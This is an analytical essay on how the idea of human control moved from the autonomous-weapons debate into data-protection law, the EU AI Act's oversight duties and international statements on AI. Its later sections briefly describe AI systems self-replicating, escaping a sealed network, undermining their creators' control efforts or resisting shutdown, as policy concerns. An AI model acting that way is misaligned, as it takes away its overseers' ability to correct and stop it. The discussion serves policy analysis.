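The average time per file can also mislead. The reviewer might spend 30 seconds on each of 180 files and 19.5 minutes on each of the other 20. Those 20 claimants may well have had a meaningful review, but the other 180 probably did not, unless their cases were simple enough to check in half a minute. If the program chose which 20 files deserved attention, it also influenced who got a human decision.

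The two changes show that the reviewer has the authority to depart from the program, at least sometimes, and uses it. They do not show whether the reviewer is competent or looked at the relevant data in the remaining 198 files. Article 22 protects each person against a solely automated decision, so careful review of someone else's file does not help a claimant whose own file the reviewer never opened.

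The figures matter more under the SCHUFA ruling. An office that follows its program in 99% of cases, or in 38 out of 40 refusals, seems to draw strongly on it. But a court would probably want to know why the staff agreed with the program so often before ruling on who had really made the decision.

### "Meaningful" enters British law

Article 22 still applies in the EU, but the UK has replaced it in its own version of the GDPR, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made the change. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, which puts an idea from the regulators' guidelines into statute. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

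This wording closes an apparent gap in earlier British guidance. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* listed "no human involvement" as one condition for applying the old Article 22, so a hurried reader could have concluded that a person's click was enough to take a decision outside the article.

But the same Act reduced the consequences of failing the test. A British organisation no longer generally needs a contract, a law or explicit consent before making a significant decision solely by computer, although tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. It must instead provide safeguards by informing people about the decision and allowing them to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The test of "meaningful" involvement therefore restricts automated decisions less than it did and serves more to determine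 who gets these safeguards.

The ICO has since consulted on new guidance, asking organisations whether they agreed with its definition of a solely automated decision, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO consults on automated decision-making, including profiling*. The regulator had also warned employers about automated recruitment. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* advises them that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Even a careful recruiter would fail this test if they read applications only after the software had sent the rejections.

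Supervisors elsewhere have moved from defining human involvement to asking what makes it effective. In 2025 the Dutch data-protection authority consulted on guidance about "meaningful human intervention", which covers practical obstacles such as time pressure on staff. The term combines "meaningful", from the Working Party, with "intervention", from Article 22, so its wording can be explained without the weapons debate. The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 definition of oversight doesn't come from a weapons text either.

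### The proposed new Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The three grounds for solely automated decisions would remain, but an organisation could rely on a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

The 2018 guidelines were stricter than the proposed wording. They said automation isn't "necessary" for a contract if an effective and less intrusive method exists. Their example of when it may be necessary was an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications and can't practically draw up a shortlist by hand. Under the proposed wording, an employer with fifty applications might be able to use the same ground.

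The proposal keeps the word "solely", so organisations and courts would still have to distinguish real reviewers from token ones. But companies would have less reason to fake a review, because they gain little from pretending that a person made a decision they are allowed to automate openly. An applicant rejected by a computer could then ask a person to review the decision, though that reviewer might also have 200 files to clear that day.

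## From a limit on lethal force to a duty that can be documented

Data-protection law concerns whether a person took part in a decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies earlier, while engineers are designing the system, and requires them to make sure people can oversee it. It covers only "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, and others are for uses listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and border control.

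The Act divides the work between two parties. The *provider* develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. The *deployer* uses it professionally. If a housing office buys a program that scores benefit claims, the software company is the provider and the office is the deployer.

### What the provider must make possible

The European Commission publishes the text of Article 14 as it has stood since July 2026. The article begins with a general duty to design the system, including its interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Much like "meaningful" in 2013, "effectively" excludes oversight that exists only in name.

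Under the second paragraph, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether they arise from intended use or foreseeable misuse. This applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so oversight is partly a backstop for what good data and testing have not prevented. The campaign group Article 36, by contrast, saw control as necessary to any attack, however well the weapon works.

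Under the third paragraph, the measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the housing program, a built-in measure might be a screen that blocks a refusal until an official has opened the file. A measure for the deployer might be to recheck fifty refusals every week.

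The fourth paragraph lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
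- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

The provider has to make all of these possible, but the article does not require an overseer to do any of them in a given case. A program could refuse housing claims that no official has read and still comply, if trained staff monitor it and can reverse its refusals. Each of those refusals would still be a solely automated decision under the data-protection test of meaningful involvement.

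Awareness of over-reliance is the hardest item for providers to deliver, because they can put a warning on the screen but can't make anyone act on it. Human overseers often miss a machine's errors. One reason, according to a practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, is that people can't always see how a model reached its result.

### The two-person check

The last paragraph of Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

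This part of Article 14 most resembles the demand of 2013 because it applies to a single decision and forbids the deployer to act without human judgement. But it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A stadium that scans the crowd for banned fans would need two people to confirm each match, while a border post might need only one, even though a mistake at the border could do someone far more harm than being turned away from a stadium.

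### What the deployer must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Support could well include time, since an official with two minutes for each file may be competent and have full authority but still be unable to oversee anything. The Act doesn't specify how much time is enough, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

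Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must tell people when a system on the Act's list makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. A public authority may not use a system that is missing from the EU's database of high-risk AI.

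Police face further limits when they search recorded footage for a suspect's face. They generally need authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

### Fines and inspectors

Under Article 99, a provider or deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. The 2026 amendments made the *lower* figure the maximum for "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would therefore risk a fine of up to €3 million rather than €15 million.

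National market surveillance authorities enforce most of this. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems that come from the same company or corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model. The Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority.

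Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined, so a government could exempt the border police from penalties that a private employer would face for the same failure.

### Later dates and missing standards

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them. Parliament approved the amending regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

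| System | Article 14 and the related duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's list, such as hiring or border control | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Parts of the EU's large migration and security databases that were in place before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The last of these dates comes from eu-LISA (2024), the agency that runs the databases, and the 2026 amendments did not change it. Other systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption covers the model rather than the individual unit, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards. Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's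 separate machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2028.

Regulators therefore cannot yet fine anyone for breaching Article 14. The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay mainly on late technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

The standards matter because a system that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law. Whoever writes the standard on oversight will largely decide what "effectively" means. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing that Parliament's staff updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on how providers manage quality, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The European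 Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open.

Official guidance is incomplete too. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, help companies work out whether a system is high-risk. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. In the draft, the European Commission (2026) says that the guidelines are not binding and that others will follow on how to meet the requirements. Companies would look to those later guidelines for help with Article 14. The Commission has also consulted on a questionnaire for deployers that must assess a system's effect on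 fundamental rights (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, has written its own guide to human oversight.

### Why the Act does not cover weapons

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, reports that negotiators settled this wording in the final stage of their talks.

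The preamble explains the exclusion partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* also gives the reason that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI "in the context of the use of lethal force". ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a proposal for amendments from a group that works on civil society law, shows that this reasoning was already in a 2021 compromise text from Slovenia's presidency of the Council.

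International law binds armies, but states have never agreed on how much human control it requires. So the EU left lethal force to the CCW, where a single government can block a rule, and wrote detailed duties covering software that scores job applicants.

The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not its technology. If an army lends a surveillance system to the police, the Act applies to the police's use of it. A company that sells one product for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, although the army's own use remains excluded.

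### Was the phrase in the drafts?

Article 14 uses the term "human oversight", not "meaningful human control". The Commission used "human oversight" in its White Paper of February 2020 and its proposal of April 2021, and Parliament kept it as the heading when it amended the proposal in June 2023. The most likely source is the 2019 ethics guidelines, which had already used the term.

In January 2021, three months before the Commission's proposal, Parliament had demanded "meaningful human control" of civilian as well as military AI. The timing shows only that the Commission could easily have chosen that phrase instead. Article 14 stays in the lowest grade on the scale of evidence for borrowing because it resembles the weapons debate in subject, but its wording has only the word "human" in common.

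The duty itself changed between drafts. One of the White Paper's examples of oversight would have required a person to review a refusal of social-security benefits before it took effect. Article 14's only comparable condition on individual decisions is the two-person check. The 2021 proposal required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, which would be hard with a large neural network. The final text requires them only to "properly understand" the relevant ones. The proposal also applied the two-person check to everyone, and the exemption for police and border guards was added later.

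### Threshold and duty side by side

| | The threshold of 2013 | The duty under Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | An individual attack | A high-risk AI system |
| Duty-holder | The state, acting through the people who plan and carry out the attack | The provider, with related duties for the deployer |
| Moment | When a person judges and starts each attack | During design, before sale, and for as long as the system is in use |
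| Test of success | An informed person judged this attack, started it and is accountable for it | Trained people can understand, monitor, override and stop the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate |
| Consequence of failure | The attack is unacceptable, but no treaty attaches a penalty | Orders to correct or withdraw the system, and fines |
| Does lack of control forbid the act? | Yes | Usually not: it makes the system unlawful to sell, but only the two-person check forbids acting on a particular result |

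The right-hand column describes a product rule, like the EU's rules for lifts and toys. An inspector examines a lift's brakes and maintenance records, and does not need to know about any particular journey. This approach suits products that behave much the same way each time, but is less suitable for a system whose effect depends on whether a tired official reads the screen.

### One detector, two uses

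Suppose a company makes software that finds people in images from cameras on towers and drones. It draws a box around each figure and gives a location and a confidence score. An army uses it to choose targets, and a border force uses it to decide where to send patrols.

The Act doesn't ban any AI system specifically in migration and border control, as Verfassungsblog points out, but its list of high-risk uses includes systems that detect people there. The European Commission's examples include surveillance towers that flag human presence so that guards can respond. The Commission doesn't count software as high-risk under this heading if it detects people in distress at sea solely to help rescuers find them, even if it works in exactly the same way. The rules therefore depend heavily on purpose, and the same detector could face one set of rules on a patrol tower, another on a lifeboat and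 none of the Act's rules on an armed drone.

#### The army

An officer who orders a strike on a person flagged by software needs far more information than the flag. The software has detected a human being, who may be a fighter with a rifle or a farmer with a hoe, and the law of war allows soldiers to attack only some people. Under the 2013 test, the officer needs to know who else is nearby, what the weapon will do there, and why the software flagged this person. The officer must then start the attack by a positive action and be accountable for it. A strike by a drone that attacked flagged people by itself would fail the test, however accurate the software was.

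The evidence would have to concern that strike. A useful record would show what the officer saw and when, what other intelligence supported the flag, how long the officer considered it and whether refusing was a realistic option. A laboratory report that the software finds 99% of people in test images would help the officer decide how far to trust it, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had judged this strike. The April 2013 paper didn't name anyone to inspect such records, so the army would probably be checking itself.

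#### The border force

Article 14 requires the company to design the tower's software so that a guard can oversee it. The guard should be able to see the image behind each alert, learn that the software confuses deer with people in fog, dismiss an alert and switch the system off. The border force must choose competent guards, train them, give them authority to dismiss alerts and support them in doing so. It must also keep the logs. The two-person check doesn't apply, because the software detects people without identifying them. If the force added live face recognition, the check might apply, unless the law exempted border control.

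Much of the evidence would be documents, such as instructions for use, test results, training certificates and six months of logs. An inspector could go beyond these documents, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible methods, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. With a checklist, the inspector would confirm that the screen has a stop button and that the guard attended the course. In an experiment, the inspector could mix recorded scenes with known mistakes into a night's alerts and count how many of the mistakes the guard catches.

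#### Where the rules come apart

Suppose that one night a well-trained guard, with plenty of time and a well-designed screen, sends a patrol after every alert without looking at the images. If the army's officer launched missiles in the same way, every strike would fail the 2013 test. The border system may still comply with Article 14, because the guard *could* have looked. The border force would have a problem only if its supervisors ignored the logs or if the guard's behaviour were common.

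A company can also breach Article 14 when a person exercises real judgement in every decision. Suppose a second guard studies every image that night, checks it against another camera and dismisses all the false alerts, but the company never documented how the software performs in fog and gave it no safe way to stop. The guard's good judgement does not excuse the company as provider. Nor does compliance with Article 14 show that a person judged any particular case.

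This difference is easier to accept at the border than in war. Someone a patrol stops by mistake can usually explain and go home, so legal review can be based on the system's performance over a year. This argument is weaker if the patrol turns back a refugee who then has no chance to contest the decision.

### Paperwork or enforcement?

On one reading, human control stopped working as a prohibition when the idea moved from weapons diplomacy in Geneva to the AI Act in Brussels. In 2013 a lack of control made an attack unacceptable. Article 14 lets a decision stand even if nobody considered it, as long as somebody could have. Qualifications such as "appropriate", "proportionate" and "technically feasible" also let providers argue that they have done enough. An adviser to deployers, writing for IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, expected compliance to depend on whether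 an organisation "can show evidence of how each system is used, monitored, logged and escalated". The Act doesn't forbid a border guard to act on an alert that nobody has examined, although the border force may not use a system that is missing from a database.

On the other reading, human control became enforceable when it entered the Act. The Act identifies who must design systems for oversight and who must train the people overseeing them. Inspectors can demand the records, and a company that fails to comply can be fined a share of its turnover. The 2013 phrase has no such enforcement because the CCW's parties have yet to agree on a binding instrument. A modest duty that inspectors can enforce may protect more people than a rule that forbids an attack in principle but binds no government.

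The Act doesn't apply to weapons, so the change was not the trade of prohibition for enforcement that both readings describe. The Act provides no inspectors for the attacks that the 2013 phrase was about, and there was no existing ban on uncontrolled civilian decisions for Article 14 to weaken. A threshold would also be excessive for many civilian systems, contrary to the assumption behind the first reading. Few people would want an official to approve every step of a program that sorts applications by postcode.

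The first reading is stronger where a single decision can do serious and lasting harm. The two-person check shows that legislators can put a threshold into a product law, so they could have required one at the border, but they let governments opt out. The second reading relies on enforcement that can't begin until December 2027 and may never include fines for public authorities.

The unfinished standards will largely determine how much of Article 14 turns out to be paperwork. If a provider can satisfy them with a checklist, a border force could have perfect records even if its guards never look at the screen. If the standards require providers to test whether overseers catch known errors, the records would show how often guards noticed that the system had mistaken a deer for a person.

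## Keeping AI itself under human control: the phrase in international statements

Article 36 wanted people to control each attack, and the EU's AI Act requires companies to design certain products so that people can oversee them. Governments, scientists and companies have also made a broader promise to keep AI itself under human control. They use this phrase for three different aims.

*Control of a decision* means that a person, not a machine, makes a particular decision, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon. *Control of a system* means that people can correct, redirect and stop an AI system, whatever it is doing. *Control of the future* means that humanity as a whole continues to decide its own direction, including how much control to hand over to machines and whether to take it back.

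Each kind of control can exist without the others. Suppose a country builds a computer that launches missiles as soon as it detects an attack, and officers can switch the computer off at any time. They control the system, but no person decides whether to launch. Or suppose every AI system has a working off switch, but firms and armies depend on these systems so heavily that none dares to use the switch before its rivals do. People then control each system but have lost control of the future. A country might also vote to let a program allocate donor kidneys, while reviewing the results every year and keeping the power to give the job back to doctors. Its people still control their future, although no doctor decides who gets a kidney.

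### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

The most specific promises concern a single decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" that decision. The paper, which they submitted to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, doesn't mention AI.

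Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a similar statement in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This time the statement appeared in a passage about AI, straight after a sentence on AI safety. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting made a similar point.

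The Lima wording is narrower than the 2022 promise. Suppose an AI program reads radar and satellite data and warns a president that missiles will land in six minutes. No officer has time to check the warning, and the president orders a launch. This meets the Lima requirement because a person made the decision. But the 2022 promise also covers actions that *inform* the decision, and here the program alone supplied the information that mattered. The president is much like the operator who presses "fire" because a light comes on. The 2022 paper partly addresses this by promising leaders "sufficient time to gather information", but no government can guarantee that time once missiles are in the air.

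All five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty, as well as India and Pakistan, have made some such promise, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. But the association found no agreed definitions, and no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to enforce the principle. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also reports that states have no shared understanding of "human control" or "meaningful human control" in this setting.

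Two of these states, Pakistan and Russia, disagree openly about the 2013 phrase "meaningful human control". Pakistan told the UN that it supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urged every nuclear power to endorse the principle. Russia called human control an important constraint on military AI, but opposed putting the phrase into international agreements because it has no clear legal definition.

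### From "controllable" to "always under human control" in China

Chinese policy has mostly concerned control of AI systems. The government's 2017 AI plan called for "safe, reliable and controllable" development, according to MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*. In 2019, a state expert committee asked for systems that are more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, as translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019).

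In September 2021 a state committee issued norms that included the instruction "Ensure that AI is always under human control". According to CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), this includes people's right to refuse an AI service, and to withdraw from it or terminate the system's operation at any time. Withdrawing is very different from terminating, because a chatbot that one customer closes keeps running for everyone else. The norms don't specify who may terminate a system that millions of people use, and CSET points out that they include no means of enforcement and no punishments.

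China took this language to the United Nations in 2023. On 18 July its ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that states should ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur", and then that mankind must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments" (*2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, 2023). He offered control as the answer to fears of both killer robots and runaway AI.

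Three months later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) separated them again. It asks research and development organisations to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". A separate paragraph on military AI asks countries only for a "prudent and responsible attitude". In a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), Zhang asked the UN to circulate the initiative as a General Assembly document.

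Xi used the phrase in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. His speech, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control", and for measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) repeated the phrase about human control.

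### Bletchley and the scientists' red lines

At the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed a declaration that described control of AI as a problem but made no commitment to maintain it. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in the most capable models. Researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue what people want. "Appropriate human oversight" appears elsewhere in the declaration, in a list of general concerns that includes privacy and fairness. The preamble to the EU's AI Act later repeated the words about "issues of control" when discussing the risks of powerful general-purpose models.

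Senior Western and Chinese researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, went much further at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and help, and systems that can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. It adds that no system should seek undue power, give substantial help to people designing weapons of mass destruction, or be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about these dangers.

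The line on copying is strict because it concerns what a system is *able* to do, so a model that could copy itself to another company's servers has crossed it even if it never tries. A laboratory can test for this by giving a model the means to escape from a sealed network and seeing whether it succeeds. It is much harder to test whether a system has "unduly" increased its power. An AI agent that rents more computing capacity to finish a job has gained some power, and people will disagree about when that becomes undue.

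Like Article 36's phrase, each of these red lines sets a minimum below which an act is unacceptable, restoring a kind of limit that the AI Act mostly left out. Here the act is building or using a system rather than attacking a target. The scientists would also require developers to show, through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs", that their systems will not cross the lines. Countries whose rules fell short would lose access to world markets.

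In Venice that September, the scientists warned that "loss of human control or malicious use" could be catastrophic for all of humanity, as Futurism reported. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* called for developers to show national authorities that their systems were safe. At their Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts", a sentence IDAIS quotes in *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Geoffrey Hinton, Yao, Bengio and Russell signed the Shanghai statement, as did the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* described it as a call to keep AI systems under human control.

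Their next declaration, from London in 2026, concentrates on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse and treats loss of control as one of the challenges still ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). A terrorist who gets a model to design a virus already controls the model, so more control of the system would help only if it also meant control by the right people.

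### Audits at the White House

American officials in 2026 were more worried about governments controlling AI. At the summit in New Delhi, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI" and warned against "centralized control", in remarks quoted by Common Dreams.

Seven months later, on 29 September, Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's "four layers of controls and audits". Each company must monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, and ensure that they don't hack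 systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and a committee of the board receives the reports.

"Controls" here means what it does in accounting, where a rule that two people must sign each cheque is an internal control. A company could have excellent controls of this kind and still be unable to stop a model that has copied itself elsewhere, although good monitoring would make that less likely. But an auditor can check whether the controls exist, while no one can verify a promise that AI will "always" remain under human control.

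Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as telling the companies to police themselves. The accord refers only vaguely to future laws, and Amodei called it "a start". The White House has since added deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later.

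### Should people ever hand over power?

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, sets rules for AI models themselves. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. For example, it should miss a deadline for repairing a program if the only way to meet it is to use a password without authorisation. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

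Pope Leo XIV focused more on particular decisions and who answers for them. On 30 October 2026 he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). This oversight would cover both missile strikes and prison sentences. He added that many of the ethical principles are already known and that institutions are now needed to put them into practice.

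In November, AI leaders disagreed publicly over whether humans should keep control of the future. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), in Axios, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

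Anthropic replied that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

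The company's reply addressed control of a system, not the report's subject, which was control of the future. A laboratory could train models that never resist shutdown and still employ people who hope that voters will one day put such models in charge. Amodei's point about democratic processes came closer to answering the charge. But his distinction between governing and completing a task will be difficult to apply to programs whose task is part of what governments do, such as setting interest rates or deciding who gets a hospital bed.

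If people voted freely to let an AI govern, they would still control their future only as long as they could reverse the choice. An irreversible vote would let one generation give away the control of every later one.

### What the promises commit anyone to

| Text | What people should control | Who has to act | How anyone would test it | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022 | A decision, and the steps that inform and carry it out | Three governments | Not stated | Not stated |
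| China's initiative, 2023 | AI systems | Research and development organisations | A testing system based on risk, still to be set up | Not stated |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | The most capable AI models | Mainly their developers | Safety tests and evaluations | Not stated |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | A decision | Two governments | Not stated | Not stated |
| IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | AI systems | Developers and governments | Evaluations, guarantees or proofs | Loss of market access for countries with weaker rules |
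| White House accord, 2026 | AI models, through monitoring | Six companies | Internal and outside audits | The company must fix the problem |

The scientists' statement is the most demanding text here. It specifies a test and a penalty, but its signatories cannot bind any laboratory or government to them. The governments, which could pass laws, promised much less.

The phrase "human control" doesn't specify which humans have control. A government that uses an obedient AI to watch its citizens has that system under human control, but most of those citizens have less say over their future than before. Arcesati observes that "controllability" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A chatbot that reliably avoids topics banned by the state is controllable in the political sense, even though its users can't correct it. The wording also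 allows other states to interpret human control as political control.

Arcesati also mentions an essay published in the Communist Party's main theory journal the day before Xi's speech. The essay seems to favour a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. This is close to what Anthropic's critics said they wanted to protect, so it is hard to sort countries neatly by what they mean by human control.

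Xi's speech encourages open-source AI and also promises that AI will always be under human control. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download and run a copy. Each user can stop their own copy, but nobody can recall all of them. Unless "control" means something weaker than being able to stop a system everywhere, the speech's two positions conflict. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst writing in the same forum, notes that the risks of releasing weights grow as models become more powerful.

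### When vague words are useful

There is still a good case for agreeing on loose wording, and the nuclear promises are the best evidence for it. The Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea repeated the 2022 formula almost unchanged, and Pakistan endorsed the document along with the three original governments. The US Congress wrote a related principle into the defence law for the 2025 fiscal year, requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The Trump administration, which rejects global governance of AI, kept the commitment. If diplomats had insisted on defining "control" first, they might have had no formula to repeat, and an official who opposes an automatic launch system would have had no promise to cite.

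This worked partly because the rest of the sentence was precise. Everyone knows what a decision to use nuclear weapons is, and each nuclear state knows who makes it. The promise to keep "AI" under "human control" doesn't specify a decision or who makes it. A regulator who wants a stop button, a censor who wants obedient chatbots and an engineer who wants models that don't deceive their makers can all sign it without changing anything.

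Even loose agreement can start a discussion. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggested in July 2026 that AI safety may be becoming a rare shared interest for the United States and China, and that their AI dialogue, then still taking shape, could address it. The first useful question for that dialogue would be who must be able to stop which systems, and how quickly.

### How close these texts are to the weapons debate

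The nuclear promises are the most closely linked to the autonomous weapons debate, since they are about weapons and come from governments that also attend the CCW. Pakistan's statement has the strongest connection because it uses the exact phrase "meaningful human control", and Pakistan's diplomats had argued about control at length in Geneva. Pakistan most likely borrowed the phrase from those discussions, although this only moved it from one kind of weapon to another.

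In the 2022 paper, by contrast, France, the United Kingdom and the United States called their commitment "consistent with long-standing policy", and in the preceding item they promised "persistent positive control" to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations. Nuclear-armed states had their own reasons to talk about control, so the drafters didn't need to take the idea from Article 36. The Lima statement later placed nuclear control in a passage on AI, but China's norms had already used "always under human control" for AI in general three years earlier. That wording can't have come from Lima and most likely came from China's older policy of "controllable" AI. Zhang's 2023 speech shows only that the same diplomats dealt with both subjects.

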